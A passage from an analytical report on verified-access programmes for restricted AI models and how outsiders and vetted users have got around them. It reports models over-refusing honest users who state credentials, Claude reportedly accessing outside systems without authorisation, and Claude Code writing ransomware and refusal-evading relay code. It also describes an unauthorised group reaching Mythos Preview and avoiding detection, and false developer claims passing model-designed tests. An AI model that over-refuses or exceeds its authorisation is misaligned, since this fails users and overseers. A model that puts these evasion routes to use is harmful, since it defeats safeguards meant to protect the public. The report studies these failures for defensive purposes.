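- **Unconstrained products.** Clients can prompt the model themselves, for example. Anthropic does not yet allow these.

A company officer has to sign off on the service. If the firm serves clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

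OpenAI has similar limits but a different application process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the firm's workspace or API owner applies for Blue and asks an OpenAI representative about Red. Persona, an identity-verification company, may then ask the firm to complete a Know Your Business check, the company version of a KYC check. OpenAI then reviews whether the firm is eligible and suitable.

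Standard Daybreak approval doesn't cover security services that an approved firm offers to others. OpenAI also bans customers from reselling access to Daybreak, passing outsiders' requests through it or building it into a product for them. A testing firm that wants to use Daybreak for clients therefore needs to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, NCC Group and CrowdStrike among its members. Members can use the models in their services and products, but their clients don't get direct access to the models.

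OpenAI therefore depends on the partner to know its clients. Safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, but OpenAI varies them depending on the work.

### Identity, skill and the applicant's word

| Step | Who faces it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, possibly a live selfie | The bug hunter at Anthropic, and whoever applies for the firm there | Identity |
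| Business registration or Know Your Business check | The firm | Identity |
| Accreditation, flaw credits, certificates | The firm, for Anthropic's Red Team Access | Skill and professional record |
| Physical security key | The bug hunter at OpenAI | Control of the account |
| Description of the work | Both applicants | Their word, unless the company checks it |
| Staff background checks | The firm, for Anthropic's Red Team Access | The firm's word that it carries them out |
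| Permission to test a system | Both applicants | Mostly their word |

The bug hunter could pass Anthropic's check without any expertise, because it only requires her to verify her identity and describe her work. That may be reasonable for a tier meant to help people protect systems.

The last row matters most for penetration testing, which is legitimate only with the permission of the system's owner. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The confirmation covers tests not yet planned, so it can't show that any particular test will have permission. A statement of work from a smaller testing firm is better evidence of permission, but only for a past job.

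Checking every permission would be difficult because a busy firm may start several tests in a week, and many clients would not want an AI company to know which of their systems are weak. The AI companies instead ask applicants to accept terms and make formal statements. OpenAI, for example, lists legal attestations among its controls.

A statement of this kind has some value when the company knows who made it. An established firm that lies could lose its access, its clients and perhaps a court case. The threat is weaker against someone who has no reputation to protect or who lives where a court is unlikely to reach them.

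### Keeping an approved account in the right hands

OpenAI's security-key requirement makes an approved account harder to steal. The secret that proves the user's identity has to stay on the physical device, so a passkey that syncs between a phone and a laptop doesn't qualify. During registration, OpenAI also uses signed information from the key to check its model, and it currently rejects two key models by name.

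This should stop an attacker who has only tricked a user into revealing a password, but it can't stop a user from willingly handing over the key or letting someone else use a signed-in computer.

OpenAI first said individuals would need hardware keys from 1 September 2026, but its help pages gave existing users until 1 October. A user who turns off the extra account security can lose Daybreak approval and has to repeat the identity check before OpenAI will consider restoring it. The protection can also lock out honest users, since anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

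For organisations, much of the risk comes from API keys, strings of characters that let a program use an account without a person logging in. Anyone who copies a key can usually use it too. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use API keys that expire within seven days, and it accepts any form of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. From that date, it will no longer allow API keys and will require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. It recommends replacing the keys with a system that gives programs temporary credentials.

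The two higher tiers require phishing-resistant logins, company email accounts, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which routes staff through their employer's own login system, and malware protection on managed devices. The organisation attests to these controls, but Anthropic enforces some of its rules directly. A workspace in Anthropic's console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, which for the higher tiers include turning off API keys.

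OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red. By default, it also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole an API key would then also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

### What do the companies keep?

Monitoring, which depends on records, is the main way to catch users who break the rules after gaining access. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It plans to let some customers keep the data on cloud systems they control.

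The same requirement affects access through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's programme needs human review of automated safety alerts by default, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support. For now, only organisations with a retention exemption, which share the least data, can use the programme through Bedrock.

Google sells access to Claude through its cloud, but Anthropic decides who qualifies for its cyber tiers. On one of Google's platforms, customers must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Google has also restricted its own experimental model for security analysis, Sec-Gemini v1, which it offered to selected organisations and professionals for research in April 2025.

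OpenAI's use of Daybreak data caused a dispute in autumn 2026. OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some worried that they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The dispute points to a difficulty for any such programme. Security researchers handle confidential flaws, so even honest users have good reason to protect the records that help the company detect misuse.

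### Biology

*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, one of OpenAI's two separate routes for biology, lets vetted organisations apply to use its mainline models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants must provide extra information about themselves and what they plan to do.

The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. In April, OpenAI was offering it to qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). By June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

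Applicants generally need a Business or Enterprise agreement, though OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes a plan for academic laboratories at US universities, which has its own verification process. A subscription alone does not give access. OpenAI's *Request access* lists further criteria, including whether the organisation does legitimate scientific research.

OpenAI uses verified access to help some of the users it most wants to reach, as well as to keep others out. It sponsors access for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

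These routes are for organisations and laboratories, whereas the bug hunter could apply to Daybreak as an individual. An institution can supervise its researchers and control who enters the laboratory, but requiring applicants to belong to one leaves independent scientists without a comparable route.

When Anthropic approves someone for cyber work, it loosens only the cyber safeguards, so even a Specialized Access user faces the usual biology safeguards. This is in line with Wybitul's proposal to verify people separately for each subject.

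Many biological AI tools are specialised programs rather than chatbots, and they predict or design molecules such as proteins. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published a framework for managed access to such tools.

Managed access is harder for a university group to arrange than for OpenAI. Academic developers often publish their tools for anyone to download. Restricting access would require them to keep the tool on a server, check applicants and watch for misuse. A small laboratory may have neither the money nor the staff to do this for years after a project ends.

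## Do people who were never admitted get in?

Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model at least once, on the day its maker announced it. In most documented cases of leakage, though, people steal, resell or fake ordinary accounts to get models that any paying customer in a supported country could use. There is little public evidence of anyone buying or stealing access to the vetted tiers.

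### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the invitation-only model behind Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later.

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. According to an extract from Bloomberg's story in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group combined this access with an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted the new model. They based the guess on Anthropic's habits with earlier models, details of which had leaked from Mercor,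 an AI training startup.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The contract worker told Bloomberg that the members had used Mythos regularly but had not run any cybersecurity prompts. The worker said the group wanted to play with new models and could also access other unreleased ones.

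Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's computer systems. It had detected no breach beyond those systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. The technology site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

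The claim that the group did no harm therefore rests largely on the group's own word. The worker also said that members built simple websites partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. Monitoring that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to notice someone who makes none, so a more patient intruder could keep access undetected and misuse it later.

The group reportedly got access through a firm whose staff needed Anthropic's models for a different job. Anthropic's choice of partners made no difference here, because the firm was not one of the roughly 50 organisations it had picked for Glasswing. The worker had permission to use some of Anthropic's models and went beyond it, which is admitted-user misuse. The other members had no permission, so their use was leakage.

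The partners were a risk too. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and a leak was bound to happen. He also said China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had got in.

In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that if Anthropic had believed its own warnings about Mythos, it would have had excellent systems for spotting intruders. Since Anthropic apparently did not spot these intruders, he suspects that it restricted the model mainly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. But Anthropic may have taken the danger seriously and been less able to see what was happening on its vendor's systems than on its own.

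### Attacks that run on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The attacker's software searched public sources for exposed keys, tested them and spread requests across the ones that worked, which helped the traffic blend in with that of the keys' owners. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which listed people's political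 opinions.

Other attackers found AI keys while breaking into companies. Anthropic links these criminals to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Anthropic stresses that the criminals took these keys from customers and did not get into its own systems. A thief can resell a key or use it at the owner's expense. A stolen key also makes the attack look like the owner's work, which is the most serious problem for restricting access to verified users. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but if a thief then uses that account's key, the company's records point to an honest customer.

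Attackers can also use an exposed credential within minutes, as they did in cases handled by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Owners faced nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and stopped the theft.

Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys for Defense Access would have interrupted the three-week run, but someone who starts within minutes can do a lot in a week. The hacktivist could also have switched to another key. Anthropic's plan to stop accepting API keys in that tier therefore looks like a better solution than a shorter expiry.

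### Who sells access, and for how much?

Some thieves sell stolen keys and logins to brokers rather than using them. The brokers supply reseller relays, which are unofficial services that pass many customers' requests through accounts or keys registered to others. Unit 42 calls these relays "transfer stations" and finds many of them advertising on Chinese-language marketplaces.

Theft is only one source of the access that resellers sell. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers exploiting free trials, stolen credit cards, disputed card payments and companies' unprotected support chatbots. Their customers mostly want cheap access or a way round regional blocks. Some collect the answers to train their own models.

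Okta, which sells login and identity software, found subscriptions discounted by 70% to 90%. One service charged 5% to 15% of the official price for each unit of text, and openly explained that it kept prices low by pooling cloud accounts that came with free sign-up credits.

That service had 881 users, according to a count exposed by a configuration mistake. A second service had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks the services it found are a fraction of the market and that the Chinese-language ones are larger. Unit 42 estimates much heavier use, at up to tens of millions of requests a day for transfer stations. Both companies sell protection against this kind of fraud, so they have a reason to emphasise it, but the small user counts came from the resellers' own systems.

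The heaviest use that Anthropic reports came from other AI developers. Seven Chinese laboratories used Claude for what Anthropic calls illicit distillation, secretly training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Banning one account does little to stop an organisation with thousands in reserve, so Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act on them together.

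### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

People who were never admitted often don't get in. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. They found that researchers had used 17 such services in the code for 187 academic papers, 116 of them published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where some models are not officially available.

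The team then tested 24 endpoints across three popular services, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one service. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with the characteristic answers of known models.

| What the answers resembled | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The model on sale | 10 |
| The model on sale, but with marked differences | 3 |
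| A larger or newer model from the same company | 4 |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same company | 3 |
| A model from a different company | 4 |

Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check. Some of those buyers appear to have received a better model than the one they ordered, but two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small open-weight model.

In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. It can also miss problems that matter to users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the identity check matched it to the right model every time. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their findings to the other 14 services, and the models they tested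 date from 2025 or earlier.

Advertisements probably overstate leakage because of these substitutions. Someone who pays a reseller for a powerful model may get a weaker one. A seller could also falsely claim to offer a restricted model, and a buyer who had never used that model would find it hard to detect the substitution.

### Can fraud beat an identity check?

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who beat identity checks, mainly to get into financial and online marketplace accounts. The criminal used automated tools to open accounts in bulk, complete the verification steps and store the verified accounts for later. The criminal also set up lookalike websites that led victims through a genuine identity check and captured the approved session. A live selfie may not stop this second method, because the victim taking it is the person on the document.

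Anthropic does not say the criminal used either method against its own checks. But AI companies rely on the same sort of evidence as these services, so there is no obvious reason their checks would be immune.

The thousands of fake Claude accounts in the distillation cases are weaker evidence against identity checks than they appear, because many of them probably never faced one. Anthropic did not say it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live selfie until April 2026, according to Okta. It can now demand verification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Someone who opens an account with a throwaway email address and a stolen card has passed a payment check, which is little evidence of whether they could pass the review for a vetted tier.

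Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which are logins tied to a user's device, at sign-up. It has not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is some evidence in their favour, but Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have been choosing services that didn't require a passkey.

### Biology: the operator who came back

Anthropic does not offer Claude in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. This regional block is also a crude form of access control, and Anthropic's biology cases involve people who got around it. Anthropic did not name the scientists, institutions or countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

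In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to look for changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system, in work at a military research institute. Such research could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not keep the content of requests.

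Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

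In a second case, more than a dozen unrelated customers used Claude through a relay that looked like a single account, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within days. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The filter let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is also useful to someone who wants to strengthen one.

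Relays like this weaken account monitoring, which depends on each account having only one user. A dangerous series of questions is harder to recognise when it is mixed with requests from a dozen other people, and harder still if the relay spreads one customer's questions across several accounts. Relays also let more people use each leaked account. With a dozen customers each, the 95 or so leaked accounts in the earlier screening calculation would serve more than 1,100 people.

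Most of the work that reaches Claude this way may be harmless. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and its evidence about filters supports this. Two other researchers, who were redesigning toxins and venoms, worked largely without interruption because the filter targets known weapons and cannot detect a scientist's intentions. But the relay cases point to a risk for any such programme. If scientists can share other people's accounts, the company has to know who is using an account as well as check who applied for it.

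### Where stronger protections held

Attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is encouraging, but attackers had less time to misuse those models. The cases go back to December 2025, and Fable opened to the public only in June. The finding also doesn't cover harmless use without permission. The Discord group's websites would not count as malicious activity, even though its members should never have had access to Mythos.

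The criminal who defeated identity checks elsewhere also tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker first tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model and none of them worked.

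This attacker failed, but the Discord group got in with far less effort because one of its members had legitimate access to Anthropic's models. A stolen customer key generally gives access only to what that customer could already use, whereas someone who tests models for a living may be much closer to the unreleased ones. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a company restricting a model should worry about its suppliers' staff at least as much as about stolen customer keys.

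Filters also limited what one unauthorised user could do. Anthropic's regional restriction failed to keep out a researcher in an unsupported region, who spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study design.

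Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities through distillation but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic observed that they switched because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Protecting one model can therefore lead people to turn to others, including open-weight models.

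### How much can a company's own search prove?

When Anthropic reports that it found no malicious use of Mythos, the value of that finding depends on how likely it was to notice. Suppose there were N separate cases of misuse, and the company had the same independent chance p of detecting each one. The probability of finding none of them would be

(1 − p)^N.

If there were five cases and the company had a 50% chance of detecting each, it would find none only about 3% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would find none about 59% of the time. Finding none is therefore strong evidence if the detection rate is 50%, but almost no evidence if it is 10%.

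Some evidence suggests that p is not always high. The Mythos Preview group used the model for two weeks, and Anthropic responded publicly that it was looking into a report. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out that other groups could have done the same without telling a journalist. Outsiders also supplied the lead in another of Anthropic's September cases, when a research project that tracks the Wagner Group told the company about a Russian influence operation.

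Misuse by customers with zero data retention has been especially hard for Anthropic to see, as the chikungunya case showed. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that automatically monitors for misuse while keeping zero data retention. This should help from now on, but it cannot recover content that Anthropic never stored.

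A company searching its own records for a known kind of incident can still miss one. In July Anthropic reviewed cases in which Claude had accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and reported three. In September it announced a fourth that the review had missed, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Those incidents involved the model's own behaviour rather than leaked access, but a search for leaked access could also miss cases.

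Stolen keys make misuse harder to detect, because it is mixed in with a real customer's normal requests. Careful intruders are also the least likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases may make companies seem to catch intruders more often than they do.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that make it look bad, including the operator's quick return. The data retention rules in its verified-access programme should make p higher there than among customers whose content it cannot see. A company could estimate p by setting up test accounts that imitate leaked access and counting how many its monitoring staff catch. If an outside evaluator ran the test without warning those staff, a report of no misuse would be much stronger evidence.

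### Why is most leakage about ordinary access?

Buyers' motives largely explain why resellers offer ordinary models. A developer who wants cheaper coding help, or a student in a country that Anthropic does not serve, gains nothing from permission to write exploits. The resellers that Okta examined offered publicly available models such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and the services in Zhang and colleagues' audit also sold ordinary models.

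Another reason is that vetted accounts are harder to get. Anyone can open ordinary accounts in bulk with new email addresses and free credits, but an account in a vetted tier requires an identity check and often evidence about an organisation. The higher tiers also limit the number of users and require phishing-resistant logins. An approved account would be hard to replace, and a reseller who ran hundreds of strangers' requests through one would risk losing it quickly.

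However, a price list is imperfect evidence, because models in Daybreak Blue have the same names as the public versions. A relay with an approved account among its accounts might advertise nothing unusual, and its customers might notice only that the model refused them less often.

Ordinary access can also be enough to do serious damage. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into their targets without Mythos or a verified account, using models that Anthropic sells to everyone. A perfectly secure vetted tier would have kept them from using a stronger model, but it would not have stopped either of them.

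The vetted tiers may see more unauthorised access than they have so far. Anthropic says that some groups already seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Its September report covers activity up to August, when Mythos was still available only to a limited group. Since October, individuals have also been able to apply for it, which gives thieves and resellers many more accounts to target.

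## What if the expert is lying, or is not trustworthy?

Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make an approved account harder to steal, but they can't stop someone with an ordinary account from lying to the model, or an approved professional from committing a crime.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by operators it linked to the Chinese state. They used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and told the model it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, so it is hard to know how much the false identity contributed.

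### Does claiming a profession get more help?

In most experiments, claiming a profession or permission either changed little or made models refuse more often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 responded to 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. These figures count vague answers without useful detail as refusals.

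Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. But when the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a request once and accept it on a second try. All three models also date from 2024.

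A similar pattern appears in law. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. The models ran locally, so no company's filters could affect the results. Three of the models refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court, with increases ranging from about twofold to twentyfold. Two models refused more often after these claims than after a standard jailbreak prompt saying that the usual restrictions did not apply.

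The researchers then used 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs that each model refused to work on.

| Model | English, no claim | English, court counsel | French, no claim | French, court counsel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 69.0 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
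| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A court employee who truthfully stated their job to Llama in English would lose help with about half of the paragraphs, but would notice no difference with Qwen.

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 50 security tasks in *CyberDualEval*. They counted explaining a flaw as safe and building an exploit as risky, and asked three experts to rate the proof-of-concept requests in between. They then added a sentence or two in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or someone testing AI models.

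The claims made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without a claim, but claims made it less helpful with safe requests. It helped with 53.4% of those without a claim and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% without a claim to between 20.8% and 50.6% with one, so in the worst case a short claim removed more than half of its correct refusals.

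Most of these refusals probably came from filters rather than the models themselves. In the main benchmark, which used no such claims, company filters or automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the refusals by closed models. GPT-5.6 Terra itself declined only seven times, so the claims probably affected its filters, either directly or by changing what the model wrote.

An attacker who falsely claims to be authorised may succeed as long as the claim doesn't make the model refuse. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 simulated attacks using four models, including versions of Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the models that the test was authorised. If a model refused at the start, the software repeated the authorisation once, and no model refused again. This doesn't prove that the claim persuaded the models,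 because they might have helped anyway.

### Why can an honest claim look suspicious?

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate talk of authorisation with jailbreaks, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. That reaction can be reasonable. How much a claim should change the odds that a user is malicious depends on who tends to make it:

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it)

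Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious. If 80% of malicious users and 10% of honest users claim to be penetration testers, about one in 126 people who make the claim is malicious. Someone who makes the claim is about eight times as likely to be malicious as the average user, but more than 99% of the people who make it are honest.

Attackers can also change this ratio, because every attacker can claim a profession if models start trusting the claim. If models start refusing people who make it, attackers can stop, but honest users who explain their work will still face extra refusals.

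A credential is better evidence than an unverified claim because an attacker can't get one just by deciding to. The same statement can therefore be stronger evidence on an application that someone checks than in a chat.

### Can the model check the claim itself?

A model could ask questions that only an expert should be able to answer. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tried a version of this with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The user claimed to have helped develop the model, and all five refused to accept the claim on its own. The researchers then asked each model to design a test to settle it.

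Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge but wouldn't prove identity. The other three wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and detailed engineering explanations, without any inside information.

The false verification did little damage. According to Qwen's and Mistral's replies, the user's new status gave no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets. But Abbas and Xu warn that an application could have a real security failure if it used the model's verdict to decide who may use a tool. They report only one outcome for each model, which gives little idea of how often this happens.

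A better test would still measure sophistication rather than trustworthiness. A skilled attacker could pass it without cheating, and an unskilled one could get the answers from another model.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents should inspect the system they are about to attack instead of relying on the user's description of it. It proposes that agents always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, power and transport, always help attack obvious practice targets, and decide the remaining cases from context.

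The eight models tested were bad at this. On realistic websites from those four sensitive fields, six of the models refused at most 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. An agent first found out what kind of site it was dealing with and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. The agents relied heavily on web addresses, so some also refused to test harmless practice sites whose addresses looked real.

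A more careful agent might recognise a hospital's website, but it still couldn't determine whether the hospital had agreed to the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. They propose that agents refuse everyone for the most sensitive systems, which would also exclude the hospital's own testers.

### How can a business vouch for its users?

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that the model usually cannot verify who is using it. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that is best across the whole group. If the possible harm is severe enough, Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would cause it. If the harm is minor, Claude can help even when many senders have bad intentions. A plausible claim to be a doctor can justify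 more detail about drug doses, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pretend to be doctors.

A business that builds a product on Claude can provide better evidence of who its users are. For example, a hospital could restrict logins to its staff and tell Claude, in instructions users can't edit, that every user is a clinician. It could also tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs. The business must accept Anthropic's usage policies and takes on responsibility for appropriate use of its product. It can't permit anything that Anthropic prohibits outright.

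OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, similarly gives a product's developer more authority than its users. If a user's message imitates a developer's instruction, the model should give it only a user's authority, which makes the developer's approval harder to forge. However, the developer may not have checked its users, or may be lying about them, and the model usually has no way to find out.

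*sudoLLM* (2025) proposes a design in which the company running the model already knows which users are trusted experts, and the model answers restricted questions only for them. Users therefore can't gain access by claiming to be experts. The researchers used medical and legal questions as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. Verified-access programmes work on the same principle, so they are a reasonable answer to false claims in conversation. They are much less effective if a real expert is untrustworthy.

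### An approved user gets ransomware

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, when the program still had only one level of access. Claude Code had blocked his question about settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and the error message invited him to apply. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for dual-use security work but told him that some activities, such as writing ransomware, were still prohibited.

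Helton then asked for ransomware anyway, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, wrote some. He concluded that the restriction was closer to a suggestion than to a real security control.

This is one person's test. Helton does not report making the same request before his approval, so it is unclear whether joining the programme affected the result. He also gives no evidence that the code would have worked in an attack.

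Still, his account shows the difference between deciding whom to admit and limiting what they can do once admitted, which people can easily confuse. Anthropic may have been right to admit Helton, who was testing the system and published what he found. But the limit on what he could do afterwards failed, and it would presumably have failed for a malicious user in the same position.

Such limits are difficult to enforce in cybersecurity because permitted and prohibited work can be very similar. A malware analyst needs help understanding how ransomware encrypts files and avoids detection. A filter loose enough to allow that conversation may also miss a request to write new ransomware.

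### Incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks

A US prosecution provides stronger evidence that a professional record doesn't prove good intentions. In 2023, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino attacked several American organisations with ALPHV BlackCat ransomware, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. All three worked in cybersecurity. The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences* reports that Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which helps organisations respond to attacks, and that Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint.

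One victim paid them about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. They gave the people behind BlackCat 20% and divided the rest. In another attack, they caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and received four-year prison sentences in spring 2026. Martino, who was also a ransomware negotiator, received 70 months in July. The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes a second scheme, in which BlackCat's operators paid Martino for the confidential negotiating positions of five of his clients. This information helped the attackers demand as much as possible. Authorities seized $10 million of his assets.

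Before their arrest, these men would have looked like good candidates for a verified-access programme. They had real names, relevant skills and jobs at firms that do legitimate defensive work, and their employers could have vouched for them in good faith. A background check might not have helped, because it looks for known offences.

The case is limited as evidence about AI. The attacks took place in 2023, and the Department of Justice does not mention AI in its account of them. Three criminals are also too few to show how common such people are in a large profession. Access to a restricted model might not have added much to the harm, since the men could already get ransomware in return for a share of the profits. Martino's other scheme depended on his clients' trust, so no restriction on software could have prevented it.

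### What can a company do after approval?

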